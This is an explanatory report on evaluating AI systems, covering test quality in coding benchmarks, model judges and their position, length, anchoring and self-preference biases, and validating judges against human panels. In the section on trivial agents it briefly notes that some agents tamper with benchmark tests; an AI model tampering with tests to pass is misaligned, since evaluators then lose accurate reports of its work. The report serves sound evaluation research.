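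That limit is 7 to 12 percentage points, while the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points. The two kinds of error may therefore partly cancel out in a system's total score, but they are much less likely to do so in a ranking, because some systems benefit more from lenient tests and others lose more to strict ones. Each study changed the positions of at least 28 of the top 30 systems.

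### Quality control for tests

Evaluators should first have experts compare the tests with the task description. Aggarwal and Hu had AI judges consider whether the tests would pass every correct fix if several competent developers each wrote one from the description alone, and human reviewers could do the same. If some correct fixes would fail, evaluators can either loosen the test or add the missing requirement to the description. Loosening a test may let wrong fixes through, while adding a requirement can give away part of the solution.

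One round of review isn't enough. Three engineers screened each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release, and some flawed tests still got through. As with answer keys, evaluators should recheck the tasks that strong systems fail and a sample of those that nearly every system passes, because lenient tests can go unnoticed there.

The next step is to add tests, starting with any the project already has. A model can then write more. UTBoost's extra tests cost an average of $1.60 per task in model fees. A person should check such tests before use, since more than a tenth of the tasks in *SWE-ABS* initially received tests that were too strict. Wu and colleagues point out that adding a required test can never increase the number of existing patches that pass. A fall in scores is therefore not evidence that the new tests are better.

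Deliberately wrong solutions provide better evidence of whether the tests work. For the leap-year task, an evaluator could write one function that treats every century year as a leap year and another that treats none as leap years. Both should fail, and if either passes, the evaluator needs another test. Several correct functions, written in different ways, should all pass.

*SWEPatchTest* (2026) applies both checks to AI-written tests, using collections of correct and incorrect patches for 619 tasks. Wu and colleagues report that the best set-up wrote tests that distinguished the original bug from the developers' fix on 59% of tasks. Its tests accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one on only 9% of tasks. Some patches may be mislabelled as correct or incorrect, because the labels come from the original benchmarks' tests.

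Another simple check is to run trivial agents. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and so should one that lists every possible answer. For τ-bench's impossible requests, doing nothing leaves the database correctly unchanged, so the evaluator could also require the agent to tell the customer why the change isn't allowed. A known correct solution should get full marks. The evaluator also has to prevent the agent from accessing the tests, since some agents tamper with them.

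Some tests give different results on the same code, for example because they depend on timing or a network connection. Evaluators can find these tests by running each one repeatedly on a known correct solution. Wang and colleagues did this 20 times for each test that had exposed a problem, and discarded the unstable ones. Twenty runs will catch a test that fails often, but a test that fails at random 5% of the time has a 36% chance of passing all 20. With 100 runs, that chance falls below 1%.

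Evaluators need to check that their software records test results correctly. SWE-bench's log parser could misread a test's name when the entry ran over two lines. After correcting this and other faults, UTBoost found 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified that the benchmark had wrongly recorded as passing. If evaluators publish the full log and the result of every test, other people can find such mistakes without rerunning the tests.

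## The case for model judges

Much of what people ask chatbots to write, such as letters of complaint, lesson plans and replies to worried patients, has many good versions and can't be tested by running it, as code can. A model judge can read the whole text and apply any rubric the evaluator writes, as many times as needed. MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, collected 2.5 million such judgements in six months.

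Model judges can also be fairly accurate. An evaluator who can't afford experts often has to choose between crowdworkers and a model, and in some tests the model's scores were closer to the experts' scores than the crowdworkers' were.

Using models as judges became popular after MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark that used GPT-4 to judge chatbots' answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time on MT-Bench, about as often as people agreed with each other.

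### How a model judge works

The evaluator writes a prompt with the task, the output, a rubric with a scale, and instructions for formatting the reply. The simplest way to get a score is to have the model write one and a program extract it. Evaluators often ask for reasons too, preferably before the score, so that the reasoning can influence it.

Evaluators can also calculate a score from token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that when it reaches the score, the model gives "3" a probability of 10%, "4" 60% and "5" 30%. The written score would most likely be 4, but the weighted average is 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2. The average can distinguish two outputs that would both get a written 4. But some providers don't disclose the probabilities, and when a model reasons before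 answering, one number often gets nearly all the probability.

In pairwise judging, the evaluator usually asks the judge twice, swapping the order of the two outputs. An output wins only if the judge picks it both times. Otherwise, the result is a tie.

Evaluators can also combine the verdicts of several models. As with crowdworkers, this helps less if the judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models gave the same wrong answers as another judge, Jev Choice, more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

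Running the same model several times helps only if its verdicts vary. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, five runs of Claude Opus 4.5 agreed almost perfectly (kappa of 0.983), so repeating the judge would have changed very few verdicts, right or wrong. Judges from two different companies, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed less (0.746).

### One rubric or a more elaborate method?

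Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways to set up a model judge for RAND, a research organisation:

- The single-rubric method gives the judge the experts' rubric in one prompt.
- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail first.
- The list-of-items method checks each required item separately and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into smaller criteria, which software then weights.
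- Prompt optimisation uses software called DSPy to revise the prompt repeatedly until it does well on practice examples.

The researchers tested these methods on four sets of outputs that people had already scored: 235 school essays, 48 answers to specialised biology questions, records of AI agents trying to order DNA, and 596 replies to harmful requests. They measured the average distance between the judge's score and the human score as a share of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 6, for example, a miss of one point is an error of 0.167. These are the errors for GPT-4.1, where lower is better:

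| Method | Essays | Biology answers | DNA orders | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | not tested | 0.144 | 0.086 | not tested |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | not tested | not tested | 0.235 |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |
| Non-expert people | 0.159 | 0.187 | not tested | not tested |

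The single rubric was best or nearly best on every set, though a faulty prompt, rather than a poor method, may explain why some of the elaborate methods failed. With prompt optimisation, four of the five models had the same error on the DNA orders, 0.188, which could happen if the new prompt made them all return the same score every time. Still, an evaluator should probably start with the experts' own rubric and add steps only if they reduce errors on the task at hand. A weaker judge may need the extra steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error on biology fell from 0.263 to 0.155 when it checked one item at a time.

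The comparison with non-experts is encouraging but small. On biology, the non-experts were three research assistants who had taken at most introductory college courses in the subject. Their average error was 0.187, against 0.120 for GPT-4.1. In the strictest analysis, which controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 1.5 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. The baseline error in that analysis was 0.137, so it probably compares the model with one of the more accurate assistants rather than all three. On essays, the model's advantage over three administrative assistants was 3 points and remained significant.

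All five models are now superseded, so the study is a better guide to methods than to the accuracy of current judges.

### Physicians write the criteria and a model applies them

*EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) describes how HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of health advice, divides the work of judging: physicians write the criteria and GPT-4.1 applies them. By that paper's description, the test has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria, each worth positive or negative points.

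Suppose someone describes chest pain. The rubric might give 10 points for advising an emergency call, 6 for plain language and 4 for asking about other symptoms, and subtract 8 for suggesting that the person wait until morning. A reply that urges an emergency call in plain language but adds that waiting until morning is also fine would earn 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 of the 20 available points, or 40%.

GPT-4.1 grades one criterion at a time. When *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's grader on 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, it sent a separate request for each of 41,180 criteria. This resembles criteria decomposition, which did badly in RAND's study on harmful requests. But in RAND's study a model split up a general rubric, whereas HealthBench's physicians wrote most of their criteria for a particular conversation.

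OpenAI compared the grader's verdicts with physicians' using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for "met" combines the share of a judge's "met" verdicts that are right with the share of met criteria that the judge finds. Macro-F1 averages that score with the equivalent score for "not met". GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians when each is compared with the others. If two physicians disagree about a criterion, any verdict contradicts one of them, and Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this disagreement limits how high any grader could score.

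The physicians' labels cover only 34 general criteria that many conversations share. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) found that model judges agreed with each other much more often on criteria written for a specific question than on general ones. So the published check probably covers the criteria that are hardest to apply consistently. The specific criteria, which make up most of the benchmark, may be easier to apply consistently, but agreement between models doesn't show that their verdicts are right.

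In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, a successor to HealthBench for clinicians' work. It covers consultations, documentation and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) lists both benchmarks among the tests the company uses to track its models.

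Another medical benchmark, *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), reports closer agreement. Its automated grader reached a macro-F1 of 0.930 against the majority of three physicians, while individual physicians averaged 0.904 against their colleagues. The paper cautions against concluding that the grader is better than physicians, partly because some criteria were ambiguous. The grader may also do worse on other models' answers, since all the answers it graded came from one model.

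### Four biases and how to measure them

A judge with position bias prefers an output because of where it appears. Evaluators can measure this by swapping the outputs and counting how often the verdict changes. Judges can differ greatly on this test. Figures from a study by Yang and colleagues imply that when two answers were about equally good, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same one in both orders about 84% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B, a much smaller model, did so about 1% of the time. On the other pairs, Llama's choice changed with the order or it gave no usable answer.

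Length bias is harder to measure, because a longer answer may be better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank one another's answers to 620 questions from clinicians. Doubling an answer's length went with a rank 1.31 places higher out of eight, though the longer answers may have covered more. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of model judges, controls for this by comparing the judge with people on the same pairs. If people prefer the longer answer 55% of the time and the judge prefers it 65% of the time, the bias is 10 percentage points. *PRIMEAPE* also looks at pairs that people called a tie, where quality is unlikely to explain a judge's preference for the longer answer.

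Anchoring means giving too much weight to a verdict already in the prompt. Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, studied software that decides whether two database entries describe the same thing. Model judges rated each decision from 0 to 10. When the researchers reversed the displayed decision but left the evidence unchanged, the rating changed by more than two points for 53% to 99% of pairs.

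A judge should lower its rating when a right decision becomes a wrong one, so a large change isn't necessarily a fault. But the judges often couldn't tell right decisions from wrong ones, which is more worrying. They rated the right decision higher between 12% and 87% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When the models saw only the two entries and made their own decision, they rated true matches above non-matches 93% to 95% of the time on medical terms. That task may have been easier, because many of the non-matches were random pairs, which are easy to recognise. Even so, evaluators should hide earlier verdicts and other judges' marks from a model judge, as they would from an expert.

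#### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own model's outputs. Counting how often a model picks itself doesn't measure this tendency, because the model's answers may be better. In the study by Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own medical answers above 99.4% of competing ones, but the eight judges together also ranked its answers first by a wide margin.

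The researchers therefore compared how different judges ranked the same answer:

self-preference = average rank from the other judges − rank from the model's own judge

A model's bias is the number of places higher it ranks its own answer than the other seven judges do on average, so if they place the answer fourth and it places it second, the bias is +2. All eight models favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The names were hidden, and revealing them on a subset of 200 questions slightly reduced the bias, from 1.24 places to 1.15. The cause is therefore probably something in the text, such as style or a shared idea of what a good answer includes, and hiding names won't remove it.

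Yang and colleagues used a different method and got mixed results. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 everyday questions, and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other on a 10-point scale as equally good. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs of equally good answers in both orders. The researchers counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, and subtracted how often it chose a preselected answer when other models had written both answers. The subtraction removes the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers.

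LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of 22.9 points against its own answers. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral. One of those three, Llama-3.2-3B, seems neutral only because it almost never made a consistent choice.

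Both studies define quality by the opinions of other models, so a judge that ranks its own answer unusually high could be right while the others share a mistake. Yang and colleagues checked some of their pairs with human experts, who agreed 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equally good. The physicians' review in the medical study is still incomplete. PRIMEAPE has the best design of these studies. It measures how much more a judge favours a related model than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges.

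Yang and colleagues had models pick a winner on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference in the strongly biased models by an average of 31.5%. Most of the bias remained, so a judge from another model family is a safer choice.

### Circularity

Even a judge with no self-preference can make the same mistakes as the system it scores. A model that wrongly treats two medicines as safe together may recommend the combination as a chatbot and approve that advice as a judge. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, an essay on the University of New Hampshire's computer science site, calls this circularity. Its main concern is that such a judge gives high scores with no warning that they are wrong.

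The essay also argues that a better prompt can't solve the problem. That is probably right if the prompt adds no new information. A correct reference answer does add information, and Krumdick and colleagues found that it helped most on questions the judge couldn't answer itself. The essay proposes a similar remedy, in which people list the facts a good answer must contain and a model checks for them. If a model writes the list, the list can have the same blind spot.

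Evaluators can test for circularity, where a model judge shares the weaknesses of the models it grades, by having the judge answer the questions itself. The judge has this problem if it passes far more bad answers on the questions it gets wrong than on those it gets right.

Using a different model or giving the judge tools may not be enough. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 review 90 software patches by various AI agents, each at three levels of effort. The reviewers could run the code and write their own tests. They still accepted the patch in 290 of the 495 reviews of wrong patches (59%), and rejected it in 27 of the 315 reviews of correct ones (9%). More effort helped, but even the best setting, Opus at high effort, accepted 45% of the wrong patches.

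Those error rates may be too high, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the task description may not have required what the failing test checked. A shared blind spot is also only one possible cause of the errors. The wrong patches had all passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, so their mistakes were easy to miss.

### When real failures are rare

The code reviewers were too lenient, but a judge that monitors a finished product can easily flag too much. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers contain a serious mistake. A judge that catches all ten and wrongly flags just 1% of the rest will raise about 110 flags, of which only 9% are right. The share of flags that are right is called the judge's precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of outputs that are actually bad.

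*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how MagicSchool used 21 model judges, each looking for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or unearned praise. The judges gave about 52,000 verdicts on 2,482 invented test cases and raised 4,002 flags. Only 24 of the flags were right, a precision of 0.6%.

The team made three changes. First, most judges now had to fail an output several times in a row, up to five, before flagging it. If a judge wrongly fails a good output 10% of the time and its runs are independent, it will fail that output three times in a row only 0.1% of the time. But requiring repeated failures also means missing more bad outputs. A judge that catches a bad output 90% of the time will fail it three times in a row only 73% of the time.

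Second, the team made many of the rubrics less strict, for example by requiring a failure to be unambiguous or to affect most of the response. The old rubric for excessive praise counted complimentary phrases, so it flagged warm but specific feedback on a student's work. Third, the team chose the best model for each judge.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Correct flags | 24 | 43 |
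| False flags | 3,978 | 45 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| False flags as a share of all verdicts | 7.6% | 0.09% |

Precision is still only about half because the base rate is low. Fewer than one verdict in a thousand was a false flag, but correct flags were about as rare.

To check that the new judges weren't too lenient, the team wrote 570 obvious failures, and the judges caught all of them. But some judges were tested on only 12 of these, so their true detection rate could be as low as 73.5%. The obvious cases also don't measure how many borderline failures the judges now miss. The softer rubrics deliberately narrowed what counted as a failure. That makes sense for a list of failures that analysts use to improve a product, but Rohlfs and colleagues say their rule for repeated runs would be inappropriate for moderating live conversations.

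The before and after figures aren't perfectly comparable, because people checked all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules settled some of the earlier ones. The team also adjusted the judges on the same 2,482 cases it used to measure the improvement, so the gain will probably be smaller on new cases. It made the three changes together, so nobody knows how much each contributed.

### Quality control for model judges

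Evaluators first need qualified people to label a set of outputs from the target task. Running the judge repeatedly can't replace these labels, because repeated runs reveal only random variation, as *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains. The paper recommends reporting false accepts and false rejects for each line of the rubric, so evaluators can see which lines to rewrite.

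The set needs enough bad outputs to measure false accepts. If a judge passes 10 of 50 bad outputs, the 95% confidence interval for its false-accept rate runs from 11% to 33%. If bad outputs are rare, evaluators may have to search for them or create some. They should also try a few wordings of the prompt, since a judge whose verdicts change with a harmless rewording isn't ready for use.

The next step is to keep the judge's exact version, prompt and settings constant. At MagicSchool, a provider's upgrade to one judge cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't become worse. If a provider retires a judge, the evaluator should rescore saved outputs with its replacement. Applying a simple correction to the old scores instead may not work. When MeditronFO replaced HealthBench's grader, one model's score fell by 6.4 points on the shared criteria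 but rose on the full benchmark.

For pairwise judging, evaluators should have the model judge each pair in both orders and report how often the verdict changes. A high rate means either that the judge is weak or that the outputs are too similar to rank.

The judge should also come from a different model family than the systems it scores. This is difficult when a benchmark covers every major developer. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, handles this sensibly by also reporting a model's rank under a second judge when the model and the first judge come from the same developer.

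Finally, evaluators need to validate the judge again after any change to the model, the prompt, the rubric or the kind of output. *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the nose and throat, shows why one check isn't enough. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with physicians on 81.4% of criteria in one sample, more than any other judge, but on only 70.5% in another. GPT-4.1 stayed at about 78% in both. Part of the drop may be luck, because the top judge in one sample has often done better there than it usually would. An evaluator who tries several judges should therefore choose between them on one set of labelled outputs and measure the winner's accuracy on another.

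## Does agreement with people show that a judge is valid?

Developers usually validate a model judge by comparing its scores with people's, and if the two match closely, they let the model replace the people. Supporters argue that nothing better is available for a quality such as helpfulness, because human judgement defines a good answer. Critics reply that a close match shows only that the judge resembles the particular people who supplied the ratings. A different panel might have rated the same outputs differently, which would have made the judge look much worse.

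### One judge and two panels

The critics' best example is SummEval, a dataset of 1,600 summaries that 16 summarisation systems wrote for the same 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The SummEval paper found almost no correlation between the two panels' average scores, and used the experts' ratings from then on.

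In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used a model judge, Qwen2.5-32B, to score the same summaries. Its scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average ratings, depending on the quality being scored, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. A developer who might have adopted this judge based on the experts' ratings alone would have rejected it based on the crowdworkers'.

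A weak judge doesn't explain the gap. Narayanan tested six sizes of the same model, the largest with 64 times as many parameters as the smallest. The average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.55 for the largest, while the correlation with the crowd never exceeded 0.05. The experts' average predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random either, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four.

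To find out what each panel was responding to, Narayanan calculated how much of the variation in scores depended on which system had written the summary. Statisticians call this share eta squared:

η² = variation between group averages / total variation

Suppose system A's two summaries score 4 and 5, and system B's score 1 and 2. The overall average is 3, and the squared distances from it add up to 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Replacing each score with its system's average, 4.5 or 1.5, gives squared distances that add up to 4 × 1.5² = 9. Differences between the systems therefore explain 9/10 of the variation in scores. If A's summaries scored 1 and 5 and B's scored 2 and 4, both systems would average 3, and differences between them would explain none of the variation.

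Across the four qualities, the shares in SummEval were:

| Scores from | Explained by the system | Explained by the article |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.18 to 0.34 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Crowdworkers | about 0.01 | 0.11 to 0.16 |
| Model judge | 0.32 to 0.45 | 0.13 to 0.18 |
| Expected by chance | 0.009 | 0.062 |

The crowd's scores showed no detectable difference between the systems that the benchmark is supposed to compare. The scores did vary by article, so the crowdworkers may have been responding partly to something that all 16 summaries of an article shared, such as how interesting the story was.

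A panel can also separate systems for the wrong reason. For example, SummEval's systems wrote summaries of different lengths, and the model judge's scores varied with length. Removing the effect of length lowered the judge's average share only from 0.395 to 0.369, so length mattered little in this case.

Nobody knows why the two panels differ so much, and the procedure could be a cause as well as expertise. Both panels received the same instructions, but the experts rated in two rounds and could see one another's first scores during the second. Agreement among the experts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.41 to 0.71. The crowdworkers rated once, with an alpha of 0.49, slightly above the experts' initial value.

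Another possibility is that someone attached the crowd's ratings to the wrong summaries of the right articles by mistake. The crowdworkers would still agree with one another, and the ratings would still depend on the article but contain no information about the systems. Narayanan checked the number of ratings and the agreement within each panel, and neither check would reveal this mistake.

The result also comes from a single dataset. Narayanan examined 13 resources for validating judges, and only SummEval had everything needed to repeat the analysis on individual outputs. Narayanan cites a 2021 machine translation study in which professional translators and crowdworkers ranked systems quite differently. Still, a correlation near zero is probably unusual. Chatbot Arena's users, for instance, usually agreed with experts.

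### Correlation ceilings

A low correlation can also result from noisy human ratings, and evaluators can estimate how much noise matters. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k raters:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, which Narayanan estimated from the correlation between two raters on the same panel. For the crowd's coherence ratings, r was 0.493, so the reliability of the five-person average was 5 × 0.493 / (1 + 4 × 0.493) = 0.829. The highest correlation a judge could be expected to reach with that average is the square root of 0.829, or 0.911. Even a judge that perfectly measured what the crowdworkers' ratings had in common would fall short of 1, because it couldn't predict the noise left in their average.

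Some evaluators divide the observed correlation by this ceiling to correct for noise. On coherence, this raises the judge's correlation with the crowd from 0.030 to 0.033, and its correlation with the experts, whose ceiling was 0.890, from 0.568 to 0.638. Both panels are reliable by this measure, yet the judge looks useless when compared with the crowd and good when compared with the experts.

The correction can't reveal that a panel is measuring the wrong thing, because it treats everything the raters share as signal. If all five crowdworkers rate the news story instead of the summary, the correction counts their shared opinion of the story as reliable measurement.

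The formula also assumes that raters make their errors independently. SummEval's experts had seen one another's scores, so their reliability is probably overstated.

### When models agree with people as often as people agree

The strongest evidence for the other side comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026). The three researchers drew 100 texts from each of 14 published political science studies. They and 13 language models then answered the same yes-or-no question about each text, such as whether it concerned fiscal policy, using the same written instructions.

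On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, the average alpha between them was 0.61. The average alpha between the models and the researchers ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 for all but the oldest model. On the other seven tasks, it fell to 0.28 between the researchers and to 0.29–0.44 between the same models and the researchers.

Models also tended to disagree with the researchers on texts where the researchers disagreed with each other. On the more reliable tasks, a model's answer matched one researcher's on about 89% of texts when the other two researchers agreed, and on 66% when they were split. Clearer instructions improved agreement for both people and models. When the team rewrote the rules for one task, alpha between the researchers rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 or more with the researchers.

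Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence when a model disagrees with it. Either the model or the person may be wrong, or the text may allow both answers. They treat agreement as one piece of evidence for validity among several, not as proof.

Their results conflict less with SummEval than they first appear to. They also recruited 165 crowdworkers, who agreed with the researchers much less than the models did. So this study, like SummEval, had two human panels, and the models resembled one more closely than the other.

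The study is also limited as evidence about judges because its texts were political documents rather than AI outputs, and its three human coders were doctoral students with similar training. If the students and the models misread a text in the same way, their agreement would look like success. The researchers did compare samples of the students' answers with those of the original studies' coders and of subject experts, and found no systematic sign that the students disagreed with either group more than with each other.

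#### How noise can flatter a judge

Similar overall agreement can hide important differences. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied a task in which five people decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In one set of sentence pairs, alpha was 0.70 between the five people and 0.72 between their majority answer and Claude 3 Sonnet's most common answer, so the model looked as good as a person.

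The five people were unanimous on 58% of the pairs. On those pairs, the model's alpha with the people was 0.83, and it contradicted all five on 11%. The overall figure hid these errors because people disagreed so much on the remaining pairs.

Part of this gap comes from how the researchers selected the pairs. Alpha between people is 1 on unanimous pairs by definition, but a sixth person would sometimes have disagreed with the other five. The overall comparison, however, favours the model, because a majority answer is less noisy than the individual answers behind the 0.70. A fairer test would compare the model and an additional person each against the same majority answer. Even without that test, evaluators should report agreement separately for outputs on which people were unanimous, because a judge's errors there are the hardest to attribute to ambiguity.

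### Two studies where the reference matters

Raina and colleagues had three law students and three model judges assess how thoroughly GPT-5.4 reasoned about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. All six rated each step of its reasoning from 1 to 5, with the court's own judgment for comparison. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.41 between the model judges but only 0.09 between the students. Each model judge's ratings correlated weakly with the students' average, at between 0.16 and 0.33. The researchers conclude that the model judges shared a pattern of their own and weren't a valid substitute for people.

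That conclusion is probably too strong, because the students' scores were so noisy. If 0.09 is roughly the reliability of one student's scores, the Spearman-Brown formula gives about 0.23 for the average of three students, which limits a judge's expected correlation with that average to about 0.48. The best judge's correlation of 0.33 would then be about 70% of the maximum. This estimate is rough because alpha isn't quite the same as the single-rater reliability in the formula.

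Raina and colleagues attribute the students' low alpha to ratings that clustered near the top of the scale. The students' ratings were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and the students and the model judges ranked the three prompts in the same order. The model judges may therefore be good enough for choosing a prompt, but the study can't show whether their scores for individual answers are right.

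The agreement rate can also change a lot depending on which human judgments the model is compared with. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared agreement rates from 13 of them. Model judges agreed with human experts 66% to 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. But in one study, a judge that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time agreed with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

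Agreement with at least one expert is a very easy standard to meet. Suppose three experts give pass-or-fail verdicts and split two to one. Either verdict matches at least one expert, so a judge that flips a coin always meets this standard, but it matches the majority only half the time. Adding experts makes the standard even easier to meet, because they are more likely to split.

The healthcare figures also mix different measures and tasks. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 across ten studies, and correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94 across thirteen. In one study, raw agreement of 80% corresponded to a kappa of 0.59. A general statement that model judges agree with doctors about 83% of the time is therefore of little use to a hospital unless it specifies which doctors, on which task and by which measure.

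### The Alternative Annotator Test

Evaluators still have to decide whether a given level of agreement is high enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose comparing the model with individual members of the panel. The test works as follows:

1. At least three people and the model rate the same outputs, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. The evaluator sets one person aside and checks, for each output, whether the model or that person is closer to the remaining people. If they are equally close, both get credit.
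3. The evaluator calculates the share of outputs on which the model gets credit and the share on which the person does.
4. A statistical test checks whether the model's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin reflects how much cheaper the model is. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. The evaluator repeats steps 2 to 4 for every person and corrects for having run several tests.
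6. The model passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose the model is closer on 15 of 100 outputs, the person is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. Counting ties for both, the model's share is 0.80 and the person's is 0.85. The model's share is significantly above the 0.65 required with the expert margin of 0.2 (p is about 0.007), but not significantly above the 0.75 required with the crowdworker margin of 0.1 (p is about 0.2). Because the same ratings can lead to opposite conclusions, evaluators should choose the margin before they see the results.

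Calderon and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o, on ten datasets. Without examples in the prompt, none passed against SummEval's three experts, but two did when the prompt included four rated examples. On four other datasets, nearly all the models passed.

The test is clearly better than an arbitrary threshold, because it compares the model with what a person on the panel could achieve. But it still uses the panel as the standard. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the panel's majority answer, so a judge that correctly disagrees with the majority loses credit. An expert would presumably fail the test if SummEval's crowdworkers were the panel. The researchers also warn that a model can pass because the people it replaces are poor raters, and ask evaluators to report how much those people agreed with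 each other.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor from an overlapping team, works even when different people rated different outputs. It draws three human ratings for each output, replaces one at random with the model's, and measures how much alpha changes. To pass, the model may increase disagreement (1 minus alpha) by at most 10% by default. If alpha between people is 0.60, for example, it may fall to 0.56. The test repeats the calculation on many random samples to check that a pass isn't due to chance. When prompted to reason step by step, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset.

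One of their datasets contains small photographs with known correct labels, so passing can also be compared with accuracy. People label these photographs correctly 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

This is good evidence that agreement can identify accurate judges when people are usually right. It is weaker evidence for tasks on which most people make the same mistake. Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when alpha between people is at least 0.2, because a model that guesses can pass when alpha is below 0.1. SummEval's crowdworkers had an alpha of 0.49, well above the recommended minimum.

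### Outputs with more than one defensible rating

These tests also assume that one answer from each rater captures that person's view. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a rater considers several answers reasonable but has to choose one.

Suppose 100 people judge whether a sarcastic comment is toxic. Forty think only "yes" is reasonable, 20 think only "no" is, and 40 think either could be. If everyone in the last group picks "no", the recorded vote is 60 to 40 against calling the comment toxic. A judge that answers "yes" is marked wrong, although 80 people consider "yes" reasonable and only 60 consider "no" reasonable.

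People and models may break ties between ratings differently. One model might break ties much as people do but differ from them in what it considers toxic, while another might share their view of what is toxic but break ties differently. The first model can score higher on ordinary agreement measures even though the second is more useful.

Guerdan and colleagues therefore also measure what happens when an evaluator uses the judge's ratings. For a content filter, they count how often the judge and the human panel would make the same decision to allow or block a comment. For a survey of a chatbot's behaviour, they compare the judge's and the panel's estimates of how many outputs are toxic. They tested five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected by common validation methods performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by their approach.

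A simple remedy is to let raters tick every answer they consider reasonable, or to add a "maybe" option with clear instructions for when to use it. This takes more effort than a forced choice, but evaluators could do it for the validation set alone. They would still have to decide how many people must consider a comment toxic before the filter blocks it, which is a policy decision that agreement between judge and panel can't settle.

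### Evidence from outcomes

The dispute over SummEval would be much easier to settle if someone measured how much readers learned from the summaries. Researchers could give people a summary without the article, ask them questions about the story, and check whether the experts', the crowdworkers' or the model's scores best predicted the number of correct answers. They should compare summaries of the same article, because an easy story could raise both the scores and the number of correct answers. This design could also show that a judge is valid even if it disagrees with every panel, which the Alternative Annotator Test can't do.

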